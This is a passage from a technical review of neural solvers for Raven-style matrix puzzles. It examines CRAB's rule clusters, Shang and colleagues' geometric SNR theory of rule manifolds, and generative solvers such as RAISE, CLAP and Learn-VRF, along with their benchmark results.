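Shi and colleagues argue that some of CRAB's apparent errors are reasonable, because a labelled rule can contain several smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues count eight versions of RAVEN's four kinds of rule, including rising and falling progressions. A network that put rising and falling progressions in separate clusters would lose points, as in the example with 12 puzzles.

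CRAB splits some progressions, but not always by direction. Shi and colleagues found two clusters of progressions for the type of the right-hand shape in the side-by-side layout, and of the outer shape around a grid. In one, all three rows have the same values, such as 1-2-3. In the other, the rows start at different values, such as 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 3-4-5.

This division makes sense for a network that has to fill in a missing panel. If every row is 1, 2, 3, each column contains a single value, and the network can copy the missing value from another row without working out the progression. It would then be using a real pattern in the matrix, but not the labeled one. Such puzzles are common when an attribute has few possible values. With five values, for example, a progression that rises by two has to be 1, 3, 5 in every row.

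However, splits alone cannot explain the lowest scores. CRAB has only four clusters for each concept, so if it splits progressions in two and an attribute has all four kinds of rule, two of the other kinds must share a cluster. The ARI would then be 0.63 if the rules were equally common and the split were even. With only three kinds of rule, none would have to share a cluster, and the ARI would be 0.87. The averages for type (0.38) and for number and position (0.23) are much lower.

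Shi and colleagues use the outer shape around a grid to illustrate a sensible split, but the ARI for type in that layout is only 0.08. That score is an average over the outer and inner shapes, so the outer shape cannot have scored much above 0.15. CRAB must therefore have mixed different rules in the same clusters as well as splitting progressions.

### Concepts that don't match attributes

A score may also be low because a concept does not correspond to a single attribute. To check this, Shi and colleagues generated a batch of panels in which one attribute, such as colour, stays fixed while the others vary. If a concept represents colour, its vectors should vary much less in this batch than in an ordinary one. They also changed one concept at a time and decoded the result to see how the picture changed.

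On the single-shape puzzles, the concepts corresponded clearly to attributes. On the grids, several concepts shared the information about number and position, which likely explains why those two attributes scored so low. If one concept represents part of the arrangement and a second represents the rest, each rule vector may describe just part of the rule, but the ARI uses only the better of the two.

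Shi and colleagues give a related explanation for the layout with one shape inside another, saying that entangled concepts may have lowered the scores. That is plausible for the inner shape. The outer shape has a different problem, because CRAB put every puzzle into a single cluster for the shape's type, and did the same for its size, which gives a score of exactly 0 whatever the rules are.

### Answers without distinct rule clusters

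The failure on the outer shape is the strongest evidence that CRAB can answer puzzles without grouping them by their labelled rules. CRAB still answered 98.9% of the I-RAVEN puzzles with that layout correctly, its highest accuracy on any of the seven layouts.

To reach this accuracy, CRAB must have predicted the outer shape's type and size correctly in nearly every puzzle. Rules govern five attributes in this layout, two for the outer shape and three for the inner one, and I-RAVEN's candidate answers differ in three attributes. If the program chooses those three at random, at least one belongs to the outer shape in 90% of puzzles. A solver that predicted every inner attribute correctly but guessed the outer shape's type and size would score only 47.5%.

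CRAB's design makes this possible because the network that predicts the missing concept receives the visible panels' concepts as well as the rule vector, so it could make the prediction from the panels alone. Training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the penalty R_r applies only when the rule vector inferred from the visible panels differs from the one inferred from all nine. A rule vector that is identical for every puzzle would incur no penalty.

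A network can also do well without a separate rule vector. The transformer, which uses CRAB's encoder and decoder but has no rule vector, scored 98.4% on RAVEN's single-shape puzzles, slightly above CRAB's 96.6%. It did much worse on puzzles with one shape inside another, at 14.5%, so something in CRAB's design clearly helps there. That could be the rule vectors, but CRAB also handles each concept separately, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this separation explains CRAB's advantage when the missing panel can be anywhere.

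The rule vectors might still contain information about the rule even if they form a single cluster. The ARI depends only on which of the four clouds a puzzle belongs to, and vectors for different rules could occupy different parts of the same cloud. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier to predict the rule from the two numbers. For the other low scores, such as type on the 2×2 grid, counting the puzzles with each rule in each cluster would show whether CRAB had split rules across clusters, mixed them within clusters or put all the puzzles in one cluster.

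The evidence is strongest for colour, where the ARI is about 0.99 in four of the seven layouts. CRAB was trained without labels, so it must have learned to distinguish the colour rules while learning to predict panels. Its clusters are therefore stronger evidence that a network encodes rules than UMAVR's, which training on labels could have produced. They don't establish that CRAB uses the colour rule to choose its answer, because Shi and colleagues never removed a rule vector or replaced it with one from another puzzle.

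## Measuring the geometry of rule representations

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, directly measured how far apart clusters are and how widely each one spreads, which the adjusted Rand index does not measure. They included rules that the networks had not trained on, which the t-SNE plots and CRAB's cluster scores did not cover.

### Rows instead of matrices

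Shang and colleagues built SimplifiedRPM, a dataset of single rows of three panels. It has ten relations: constant, progressions of +1, +2, −1 and −2, addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR. Each can apply to any of four attributes (shape, size, shade, and number or position), which makes 40 rules. Every row follows exactly one rule. The other attributes take random values, which are resampled if they happen to follow a rule too.

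Each question has a sample row and two choice rows. Suppose the sample has sizes 1, 2, 3, like the top row of the worked puzzle. The correct choice follows the same rule with other values, such as 5, 6, 7, and the wrong choice follows a different rule, such as XOR on shape. Because each row has only one rule, a network cannot use a second, familiar rule to eliminate the wrong choice, as it sometimes can with PGM's held-out triples.

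Shang and colleagues trained each network to name the rule in a single row, using 10,000 labelled rows for each of 35 rules. They then ignored the network's final answer and took the vector from the layer before it. They tested the five remaining rules with questions the networks had not trained on, each made up of a sample row and two choice rows. They computed the vector for all three rows and counted a question as correct if the sample's vector was closer to that of the correct choice, so random guessing would score 50%.

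They repeated this with 15 random splits of the rules. Each split has 20 combinations of a correct and a wrong rule, and they tested each combination with 500 questions.

Like PGM's held-out triples, the held-out rules are new only as combinations. Each of the five uses a different relation, so the network still trains on that relation with the other three attributes. It also trains on every attribute with at least five relations. It therefore has to generalize much less than in Li's experiment, which removed progressions altogether.

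### Centres, spread and dimensionality

Shang and colleagues call the set of vectors for all rows that follow one rule a rule manifold. They describe each manifold as a roughly ellipsoidal cloud of points centred on the average vector. Its size depends on how far the vectors spread along each axis of the ellipsoid. If R_i is the spread along axis i, then R² = Σ R_i² is the average squared distance of the vectors from the centre.

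The dimensionality of the cloud is

D = (Σ R_i²)² / Σ R_i⁴.

A cloud that spreads equally in 16 directions has a D of 16. If nearly all of its spread is in one direction, D is close to 1, however many numbers the vectors contain.

The theory connecting these measurements to errors comes from research on object recognition. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object and tested whether its vectors could distinguish two new kinds, such as coatis and numbats. With one example picture of each, accuracy was 92.0%. A SimplifiedRPM question has the same form, because the two choice rows serve as examples of two new rules and the sample row must match one of them.

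Let *a* be the rule of the sample and the correct choice, *b* the rule of the wrong choice, and d the distance between the centres of their manifolds. On average, the squared distance from the sample to the wrong choice exceeds the squared distance to the correct choice by d² + R_b² − R_a². This difference varies from question to question. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides its average by its typical variation. Keeping only the largest terms gives

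SNR = ½ · (S + R_b²/R_a² − 1) / √(1/D + S·(f_a + f_b)).

Four properties determine the result:

- **Signal:** S = d²/R_a² is the squared distance between the two centres, relative to the size of manifold *a*. A larger signal means fewer errors.
- **Bias:** R_b²/R_a² − 1 compares the sizes of the manifolds. It is negative when the correct rule has the larger one, which means more errors.
- **Dimensionality:** D is the dimensionality of manifold *a*. With more dimensions, the distances between rows vary less from one question to the next, so there are fewer errors.
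- **Signal-noise overlap:** f_a and f_b are the shares of each manifold's spread that lie along the line between the centres. Spread in that direction makes the two rules harder to tell apart.

This is Sorscher and colleagues' formula for one example of each category, in slightly different notation. The version that Shang and colleagues print mistakenly omits the factor of ½, multiplies R_b² by R_a² instead of dividing, and counts the overlap with manifold *a* twice instead of including manifold *b*. Their explanation of the bias and overlap terms is correct. Both papers define R² as an average over the axes, which would make D less than 1, so the definitions above use the sum.

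### From geometry to an error rate

If the variation between questions roughly follows a bell curve, the predicted error rate is

error = H(SNR),

where H(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above x. An SNR of 0 gives 50%, the chance level. The table works through some invented cases.

| Case | Signal | Bias | D | Overlap | SNR | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
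| Starting point | 0.3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Centres further apart | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| The same, with fewer dimensions | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 31% |
| The same, with overlap | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.71 | 24% |
| The same, with a compact wrong rule | 0.5 | −0.7 | 16 | 0 | −0.4 | 66% |

In the last case, the distance test does worse than guessing. The correct rule's rows are so scattered that a sample row is often closer to the wrong rule's compact cluster than to another row of its own rule. This also happens with real images. Sorscher and colleagues found that when their network had to choose between prairie gentian and plumbago, it recognised prairie gentian 87% of the time but plumbago only 44% of the time.

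Shang and colleagues calculated the SNR for all 300 combinations of held-out rules in each network and found that the predicted error rates closely matched the measured ones. Leaving out the factor of ½ would double the SNR and change a predicted error rate of 27% to 12%, so the mistakes are probably only in the printed equation.

The match is less surprising than it sounds, because the predicted and measured errors both come from distances between the same kind of vectors. It confirms that a few properties of the clouds are enough to summarise those distances, but it isn't independent evidence that the network reasons with rules. The theory is mainly useful for diagnosing whether a network fails because two rules lie close together or because the rows of each rule are scattered. Researchers have since applied similar theories to other tasks. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New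 Situations* (John, 2026) describes a formula that uses four geometric properties to predict how well knowledge transfers to new tasks, in artificial networks and in data from rats and monkeys.

### Four networks on unseen rules

Shang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer (ViT), WReN and SCL. All four did better than chance on the unseen rules. SCL made the fewest errors, followed by ViT, while WReN and ResNet-50 had similarly high error rates.

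SCL's design probably helps. In *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (2020), Wu, Dong and colleagues built it from small networks that extract objects, then attributes, then relations, and that apply the same weights to different parts of the input. Suppose one number in each panel's vector stands for size and another for shade. The relation network processes the three sizes in a row and, separately, the three shades, using the same weights for both. If it learns to detect a progression of shades, it can also detect a progression of sizes without further training, as long as the earlier layers represent size in a similar form.

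Accuracy also depended on the kind of relation. For the 35 rules in training, the networks classified new arithmetic rows much more accurately than logical ones (AND, OR and XOR). For unseen rules, arithmetic was the hardest kind for WReN and ViT, and harder than logic for ResNet-50. These three networks had therefore learned to recognise addition in the attributes they trained on, but what they learned did not transfer well to another attribute. Testing only on trained rules would not have revealed this. Geometrically, the arithmetic rules had the weakest signal in all three networks, although their dimensionality was relatively high.

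Shang and colleagues repeated the distance test on the vectors from successive layers to find where in each network the rules become distinct. On raw pixels, the test had an error rate of 47.5%, so rows with the same rule barely resemble one another as pictures. In ResNet-50 and ViT, the SNR rose gradually from layer to layer. In WReN, it stopped rising once the network had combined its comparisons of pairs of panels. In SCL, it rose sharply at the first of the two final layers, which combine information from the whole row, then fell slightly at the second.

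### SCL and 25 people

Shang and colleagues gave the same kind of question to 25 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person practised on three questions about other rules, with explanations, then answered 60 questions from a set of 130, which covered 13 pairings of a correct rule with a wrong one. People had unlimited time and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers used attributes that people can easily distinguish, such as number, and avoided subtle differences in shade.

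For each of the 13 combinations, the researchers also trained ten SCL networks with both rules held out. SCL's average error rate was 26.8%, and the human participants' was 27.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the averages are this close partly by luck.

The average for people also combines two very different sets of results. People were wrong 11% to 23% of the time on nine combinations and 43% to 51% of the time on the other four, where they were close to guessing. In all four, the correct rule was a logical one.

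SCL tended to make more errors on the same combinations as people did. The rank correlation between their error rates was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the combinations were in exactly the same order of difficulty for both. SCL's error rates correlated more strongly, at 0.90, with the time people took to answer. None of the other networks resembled people in this way, and WReN's correlation with human error rates was −0.67, so it tended to make more errors on the combinations that people found easier.

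The 0.90 correlation may reflect little more than the difficulty of logical rules. People took between 13.5 and 20.6 seconds on average for the six combinations whose correct rule was logical, and between 6.1 and 13.2 seconds for the other seven. A crude model with one high error rate for all six logical combinations and one low error rate for the rest would have a correlation of 0.87 with the response times and 0.54 with human error rates. SCL's correlations are only slightly higher.

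SCL and people also differed on arithmetic. Across all its tests on unseen rules, SCL had about as much trouble with arithmetic as with logic. People were wrong about 20% of the time when the correct rule was arithmetic, compared with 18% for constant and progression rules and 37% for logical ones. The comparison is weak because only two of the 13 combinations had arithmetic as the correct rule, and both used number, but it doesn't support the idea that the same relations are hard for SCL and people for the same reasons.

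Shang and colleagues say that the correlations do not imply that SCL reasons like people. They add that people may have met similar rules before the experiment, and suggest a new test with relations that people are unlikely to know. SCL, however, had more practice on the task itself, since it trained on 350,000 labelled rows and the people had three practice questions.

### Unseen rules in a space shaped by trained ones

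Shang and colleagues compared each network's geometry for the unseen rules before and after training. The cluster plots of Małkiński and Mańdziuk lacked this untrained baseline. Training raised the SNR in all four networks. In SCL the signal grew strongly, but dimensionality fell and overlap rose, which cancelled part of the gain. The other networks gained less signal but had higher dimensionality and less overlap.

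They propose that training compresses the unseen rules into a space that the trained rules have shaped. To test this, they found the 35 directions in which the vectors for the trained rules varied most. Variation dropped off after the 35th direction, which matches the number of trained rules. For each unseen rule, they measured what share of its variation lay within those 35 directions. They tracked this share through training and correlated it with the signal.

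| Network | Correlation of signal with dimensionality | Correlation of signal with share in the trained directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| WReN | −0.41 | 0.29 |
| ViT | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| SCL | −0.77 | 0.90 |

They describe this compression as a general property of learning that does not depend on the network's design. Their figures support this claim well only for SCL. The average correlation in the last column is practically zero for ResNet-50 and not statistically significant for WReN.

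The compression gives some idea of how SCL handles an unseen rule. The layer that names the rule has 35 outputs, so it can use at most 35 directions in the vector, and training does little to preserve any others. If the unseen rule is a size progression, the network still has to place its rows in a space trained to separate other rules, perhaps between shade progressions and other rules about size. Rows with the same unseen rule could therefore land near one another without the network forming a new category for them. This would be a useful way to recombine familiar parts, but it might work badly for a relation unlike any in training.

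### Training for better geometry

Shang and colleagues also used the theory to design a training loss, the SNR loss, which sums exp(−SNR) over pairs of trained rules. The exponential is large when the SNR is low, so training concentrates on the rules that the network confuses most. They trained SCL with this loss on the same 15 splits and compared the result with training on cross-entropy and prototypical loss. Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss from the main experiment. Prototypical loss pulls each row towards the average vector for its rule and pushes it away from the averages for other rules.

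SCL's error rate on unseen rules was 16.2% with the SNR loss and significantly higher, 22.7%, with prototypical loss. The SNR loss did not differ significantly from cross-entropy, so designing the geometry did not clearly improve on training the network to classify rules.

The SNR loss gave higher dimensionality and less overlap than cross-entropy while keeping the signal fairly strong. Prototypical loss also gave high dimensionality, but it had the weakest signal of the three losses. This fits the theory, in which high dimensionality cannot make up for centres that are too close together.

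SCL separated the rules it had labels for almost perfectly, but the unseen rules only moderately well. For new rows with trained rules, the average SNR was 9.66, high enough to make errors practically impossible. The 16.2% error rate on unseen rules corresponds to an SNR of only about 1. This comparison is rough because it converts an average error rate into a single SNR, but the difference is large.

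### From distances to puzzles

This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the earlier cluster studies. It uses the original vectors rather than a two-dimensional map, has a chance level for comparison, and tests rules whose labels the network never received. But the labels for the other 35 rules still shaped the vectors, so the results don't show whether a network trained only on answers would separate rules.

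A network could also do well on the distance test by representing only part of each rule. Two held-out rules always have different relations. If the selection is otherwise random, they also have different attributes three times out of four. A network whose vectors encoded only the attribute, and not the relation, would get all of those questions right and guess at the others, for an error rate of 12.5%. This is lower than SCL's 16.2%, so SCL's average error rate cannot show that its vectors represent the relation in an unseen rule.

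The differences between relations are some evidence that SCL represents them, but they might also arise because a network can detect that an attribute is regular more easily when it follows a progression than when it follows XOR. Researchers could settle this by reporting the error rate separately for pairs of rules with the same attribute. To tell a size progression from a constant size, for example, a network has to represent more than the fact that size follows a rule.

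A larger limitation is that no network in the experiment completed a matrix or chose an answer. The researchers measured the distances and picked the closer row themselves. In principle, a solver could use the same vectors to complete the worked puzzle. It would put each candidate into the bottom row, compute the vector for the completed row and pick the candidate whose vector was closest to those of the rows above. The vector for sizes 2, 3, 4 should then be closer to the vector for 1, 2, 3 than the vector for 2, 3, 5 is. But Shang and colleagues did not test such a solver, and their networks trained on rows with one rule, whereas each row of the worked puzzle has two.

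The results also can't be assumed to apply to the SCL that scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN, because that network was trained to choose answers and could have a different geometry. Researchers could measure the SNR in its vectors too, but a high value would be evidence that the network encodes the rules, not that it uses them.

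## Generating the answer and changing the rule inside the model

Shang and colleagues measured how well a network's vectors separate the rules, but none of their networks completed a matrix. Other researchers have tested the link between the rule and the answer more directly. Some make the network draw the missing panel instead of choosing it. Others change the rule inside the network and check whether the drawing changes to match.

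### Drawing without the candidates

A generator that never receives the candidate answers cannot use the majority-value shortcut in RAVEN, which requires counting the attributes the candidates share. Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020), in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, built the first network that draws answers to matrix puzzles. They adapted a solver that chooses among candidates by putting each one into the third row and third column before looking for patterns. They had to remove that step because a generator with access to the candidates would learn to retrieve the right image rather than draw it. Their network compares the two complete rows and the two complete columns, combines the result with the visible panels of the incomplete row and column, and draws the missing panel.

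Training still uses the wrong answers, because the loss is lower when the drawing is closer to the right answer and further from the seven wrong ones. The network can't count candidates during a test, but it may have learned from the wrong answers which attributes the puzzle program tends to change. CRAB and RAISE avoid this by training on the matrix alone.

A drawn answer is harder to grade than a multiple-choice one. If the only rule in a PGM puzzle governs the type of background lines, any panel with the right lines is correct, whatever shapes it contains. Pekar and colleagues therefore put each drawing among the puzzle's seven wrong answers and counted how often a trained solver picked the drawing.

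| Image among the wrong answers | Picked by WReN | Picked by MRNet |
|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 76.9% | 93.3% |
| The real answer, redrawn by the generator's decoder | 58.4% | 76.5% |
| The generated answer | 58.7% | 65.4% |
| A random image from the decoder | 22.3% | 21.5% |

WReN picked the generated answers as often as the redrawn real ones, but MRNet, the more accurate model, picked them less often. Both models picked random images more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing, so when a model picks a generated image over the wrong answers, that doesn't prove the image is correct.

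Tests with people gave similar results. Three trained participants solved 72.2% of their puzzles when the redrawn real answer was among the options and 63.3% when the generated one replaced it, a difference of eight puzzles in 90. In a second study, 22 untrained people compared images only on the attribute that the rule governs. By that measure, 70.1% of the generated answers were correct, against 6.4% of randomly chosen candidates.

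### Copying from the context

A generator can still use shortcuts in the matrix, such as copying values from the context panels. Under I-RAVEN's distribute-three rule, the missing value also appears in a predictable context panel, because the three values shift one place from each row to the next, always in the same direction, as *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) explains. The missing value is the same as the one in the top-left panel if the values shift right, or the top-middle panel if they shift left. The shape types in the worked puzzle shift right, so a network could find the triangle by copying it from the top-left panel. For an attribute that stays constant, it could copy the value from the panel next to the gap.

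The frequency of each rule limits how far copying can go. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, counted the rules in I-RAVEN's 2,000 test puzzles with a single shape. The constant and distribute-three rules together cover 67% of the puzzles for type, 51% for size and 52% for colour. If the rules for the three attributes are independent, a network that could only copy from these places would get all three values right in about 17% of puzzles. (Some progressions repeat the same values in every row, which would raise the figure a little.)

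Copying would score higher in a test that offers candidate answers. I-RAVEN's candidates offer two values for each attribute, so a network that copied wherever copying works and otherwise guessed between the two would choose the right answer about 48% of the time, which is a rough baseline for the single-shape layout. CRAB's 97.1% is far above that, so CRAB must do more than copy.

### RAISE selects a rule and runs it

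RAISE, short for Rule AbstractIon and SElection, has a separate component for each rule. It fills in a panel in four steps:

1. **Encoding:** As in CRAB, an image network turns each visible panel into concepts. RAISE uses eight, each a vector of eight numbers.
2. **Selecting a rule:** For each concept, RAISE summarises the rows and columns of the matrix, with zeros in the empty place. A small network turns the summary into a probability for each of K learned rules. For RAVEN, K is 4.
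3. **Executing the rule:** Each learned rule is a set of weights for a small convolutional network. RAISE runs the selected set on the concept's 3×3 grid of vectors, which fills the empty place.
4. **Drawing:** A decoder turns the eight predicted concepts into a picture.

In training, RAISE tries all four rules for each concept and scores them by their results. The probability it gives to rule k is

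q(k) ∝ p(k | context) · p(real panel | rule k, context).

The first factor is the probability from step 2, and the second is high if rule k predicts a panel close to the real one. Suppose the model has learned progression as rule 1 and arithmetic as rule 2. In the worked puzzle, whose bottom row has sizes 2 and 3, rule 1 predicts size 4 and rule 2 predicts size 5. The real panel has size 4, so q assigns more probability to rule 1.

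RAISE also trains on some rule labels. A label lists the kind of rule for each attribute but not which concept represents that attribute, so RAISE looks for the pairing of concepts and attributes that best fits the labels. Shi and colleagues used labels for 5% of the training puzzles (300 of 6,000) in each of the four layouts without grids. They used labels for 20% of the puzzles in the layout with a grid inside a shape and for all the puzzles in the other two grid layouts.

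They compared RAISE with PrAE, the solver with built-in symbolic logic, and ALANS, which has a built-in algebraic system. PrAE and ALANS both trained on labels for every puzzle. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on RAVEN, then on I-RAVEN.

| Layout | RAISE | RAISE, no labels | PrAE | ALANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shape | 99.2 / 99.8 | 30.2 / 56.6 | 97.3 / 99.9 | 42.7 / 63.9 |
| Two side by side | 98.5 / 99.6 | 47.9 / 80.8 | 96.2 / 97.9 | 42.4 / 60.9 |
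| One above the other | 99.3 / 99.9 | 87.0 / 94.9 | 96.7 / 97.7 | 46.2 / 65.6 |
| One inside the other | 97.6 / 99.6 | 96.9 / 99.2 | 95.8 / 98.4 | 49.5 / 64.8 |
| Grid inside a shape | 89.3 / 96.0 | 56.9 / 83.9 | 68.6 / 76.5 | 53.6 / 52.0 |
| 2×2 grid | 68.2 / 71.3 | 30.4 / 30.5 | 82.0 / 84.5 | 70.5 / 66.4 |
| 3×3 grid | 77.7 / 78.7 | 32.0 / 27.8 | 23.2 / 45.1 | 75.1 / 65.7 |
| Average | 90.0 / 92.1 | 54.5 / 67.7 | 80.0 / 85.7 | 54.3 / 62.8 |

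All three solvers did better on average on I-RAVEN, where counting doesn't work. Shi and colleagues attribute this to I-RAVEN's wrong answers being less similar to the right one, so that a slightly inaccurate prediction is still closest to the right answer.

The labels greatly improve accuracy in some layouts and barely affect it in others. On single shapes, training with 300 labelled puzzles raised RAISE's accuracy on I-RAVEN from 56.6%, not far above the copying baseline, to 99.8%. With one shape inside another, RAISE did almost as well without labels as with them. It can evidently learn to solve matrices from the panels alone, but not reliably.

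RAISE's lower scores on the grids are partly due to random variation in the shapes' colour and rotation. When Shi and colleagues removed this variation, as they did for CRAB, RAISE scored 87.6% on the 2×2 grid in RAVEN and 97.9% in I-RAVEN, with labels for only 20% of the puzzles.

A generator's accuracy also depends on how closely the wrong answers resemble the right one. In another test, Shi and colleagues hid a panel anywhere in the matrix and took the seven wrong answers from unrelated puzzles. RAISE's accuracy on the ordinary 2×2 grid was 89.8% in this test, compared with 68.2% on RAVEN's own candidates. An earlier solver, CLAP, scored 67.2% on single shapes in this test and 30.4% on RAVEN. Generating an answer removes the shortcut in the candidates, but if the model is scored on a final choice, it can still choose correctly after generating a poor panel when the wrong answers look very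 different from the right one.

### Odd panels and unseen combinations

Shi and colleagues also used RAISE to look for a panel that breaks a rule. They replaced the bottom-right panel of a complete matrix with a wrong answer, then had RAISE predict each of the nine panels from the other eight. In one example, the replacement changed a shape from white to black. The largest error was in the bottom-right panel, in the concept that represents colour. The other panels in the bottom row also had somewhat larger errors, because RAISE used the replaced panel to predict them.

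These examples are good evidence that RAISE keeps colour separate from the other attributes. They are weaker evidence of how accurately it finds odd panels, because Shi and colleagues show individual cases without a score. For a score to be meaningful, they would also need to vary the position of the odd panel, since otherwise a program that always chose the bottom-right one would be right every time. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025) extends the idea by using one generator for matrices, odd-one-out problems and two other kinds of puzzle.

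Shi and colleagues report that RAISE also stayed relatively accurate on two held-out splits of RAVEN, which test unseen combinations of rules and attributes. The first split uses single shapes and removes every puzzle with a constant size from training, so RAISE has to apply the constant rule, learned from type and colour, to size. This is a small step, since the panel next to the gap already shows the missing size.

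The second split uses the layout with one shape inside another, and removes arithmetic and distribute three from the inner shape's type, size and colour. It is probably harder than intended. In the counts by Hersche and colleagues, arithmetic never governs type in any layout. In this layout, it governs size 503 times and colour 501 times in 2,000 puzzles, which is about what we would expect from the inner shape alone if its four rules were equally common. Removing arithmetic from the inner shape would therefore remove practically all of it from training, leaving RAISE with no arithmetic rule to transfer. On puzzles that use arithmetic, RAISE would have to infer the rule from the puzzle or rely on the attributes with familiar rules.

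In RAISE, the selected rule determines which weights make the prediction, so the selection always affects the answer. However, a set of weights doesn't necessarily carry out just one rule, because every set receives the concepts of all the visible panels. One set could handle several rules, or two sets could do the same thing.

Researchers could check this by changing which rule RAISE selects. If they made it use its arithmetic rule for size in the worked puzzle, it should draw a shape of size 5 instead of 4. Shi and colleagues do not report such a test for RAISE, but they had already tried something similar with CLAP.

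### Exchanging laws in CLAP

CLAP, or Compositional LAw Parsing, learns a separate law for each attribute. *Compositional Law Parsing with Latent Random Functions* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2022) tested it on three kinds of data: videos of bouncing balls, photographs of a robot arm turning an object, and simple matrices with one or two triangles or circles per panel. The matrices' attributes, such as size, shade and rotation, take continuous values and either stay constant or follow a progression.

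CLAP's encoder describes each panel with a few numbers, one for each concept. For matrices with one triangle there are three. CLAP then treats each law as a function that gives the concept's value at any position in the matrix:

value = f(row, column).

A network finds the function for size by combining the size in each visible panel with the panel's position, averaging the results, and turning the average into a law vector of 64 numbers. A second network predicts the missing size from the law vector and the position of the missing panel. A decoder draws the panel from all the predicted values.

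Before changing a law, Shi and colleagues had to find out which vector holds it. They generated batches of examples in which one law, such as the law for size, stayed fixed. They then measured how much less each law vector varied in these batches than usual:

variance decline = (usual variance − variance with the law fixed) / usual variance.

If a vector's variance falls from 2.0 to 0.2, for example, the relative decline is 0.9, which is strong evidence that the vector represents the fixed law. In the videos with two balls, two of CLAP's six functions represented the balls' appearance and the other four represented their motion.

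The researchers then swapped the appearance functions of two videos and had CLAP redraw both. The balls exchanged appearances but kept their original movements. In the robot photographs, the same kind of swap exchanged a horizontal rotation for a vertical one. For the matrices, the researchers took the laws for size, rotation and colour each from a different puzzle, and CLAP drew a new matrix that combined them.

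Changing the law vectors changes the picture, which is evidence that the network uses them to generate it. Clusters and distances can't provide this evidence because measuring them doesn't change anything in the network. The changes were also specific to the chosen attribute, so CLAP had learned to keep the attributes fairly separate without labels.

The results are less informative about rules. The network that predicts the missing size receives only the law vector and a position, so the vector has to contain the actual sizes as well as the pattern they follow. Suppose a second puzzle has an addition rule and the sizes below. (CLAP's own matrices have no addition, but it makes the problem easier to see.)

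| Row | Worked puzzle | Second puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Middle | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Bottom | 2, 3, ? | 4, 5, ? |

If CLAP had learned both laws and researchers replaced the worked puzzle's law vector with the second puzzle's, it would draw size 9, the answer to the second puzzle. Applying the second puzzle's rule to the worked puzzle's bottom row would give 2 + 3 = 5, but CLAP cannot produce that answer because the exchange replaces the sizes along with the rule. A vector that only stored nine sizes would also pass this test.

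CRAB would suit this experiment better because its predictor receives the visible panels as well as the rule vector. If CRAB uses the vector as a rule, swapping only that vector should make it draw size 5.

Shi and colleagues also judged the edited pictures by eye. They measured variance declines and the accuracy of ordinary predictions, but not how often an edited matrix obeyed its new laws. A program could measure this by reading the size, shade and rotation of each drawn triangle. The same check would also work for *GenVP*, a 2025 model that generates complete matrices from abstract rules.

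CLAP also performed poorly on harder puzzles and new laws. It averaged 17.5% on RAVEN and 32.8% on I-RAVEN in the later comparison with RAISE. When Shi and colleagues added gravity to the videos after training, CLAP kept the balls' appearance constant but put them in the wrong places. It still picked the correct frames from 17 options 98.2% of the time, but this was again a much easier test than drawing them, because the other options came from different videos.

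### Rules that researchers can read

Researchers wouldn't need to work out what a rule vector does if the network stored its rules as formulas. Hersche and colleagues built a solver of this kind, called Learn-VRF. It represents attribute values as long vectors designed so that one operation on the vectors acts like addition and another like subtraction. In terms of the values themselves, every rule has the form

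missing value = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − (c₄ + c₅ + c₆).

Each c is a weighted mix of the visible values and zero, and Learn-VRF learns the weights. To read a rule, the researchers take the term with the largest weight in each of the six places and simplify. For the single-shape puzzles, this gives the following formulas, where x₃₁ is the value in row 3, column 1.

| Learned formula | Rule |
|---|---|
| x₃₁ + x₁₁ − x₁₂ | distribute three, shifting right; constant |
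| x₃₂ + x₁₂ − x₁₁ | distribute three, shifting left; constant |
| x₃₁ + x₃₂ | addition |
| x₃₁ − x₃₂ | subtraction |
| x₃₁ + x₁₃ − x₁₁ | progression |

Learn-VRF chooses among the rules by checking how well each one predicts the third value in the two complete rows. In the worked puzzle, the last formula gives a size of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If triangles, squares and circles have the values 1, 2 and 3, the first formula gives a type of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which is a triangle.

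The formulas show details that accuracy alone would not. Under distribute three, x₃₁ and x₁₂ are equal in the first formula, so they cancel and leave x₁₁, which means Learn-VRF has learned to copy the value in the top-left corner. The progression formula adds the total rise across the top row to the first value in the bottom row and ignores the middle column. If the top row were 1, 7, 3 and the bottom row began 2, 9, the formula would still give 4. Every progression in I-RAVEN has equal steps, so training does not favor a formula that includes the middle value.

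The readable formulas simplify what Learn-VRF computes. The solver uses the full mix of weights, and its more accurate version also blends the predictions of all its rules. Running it on the readable formulas alone would show how much they leave out.

Much of Learn-VRF's success comes from choices that the researchers made for it:

- It has no image network, because it reads the attribute values from I-RAVEN's own descriptions.
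- The form of the rules suits I-RAVEN, where most rules involve copying, adding or subtracting.
- The number of rules matches the number in I-RAVEN.
- Every attribute shares the same set of rules.

In Learn-VRF, training sets only the weights inside the formulas. This was still a step towards learning, because an earlier solver from the same group used hand-written formulas.

The shared rules are especially important for Learn-VRF's best result. Hersche and colleagues removed one pairing of a rule and an attribute, such as progression on size, from the single-shape training puzzles and tested on puzzles with that pairing. Over 11 pairings, Learn-VRF scored between 98.8% and 100%. An ordinary neural network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%, averaging 42%.

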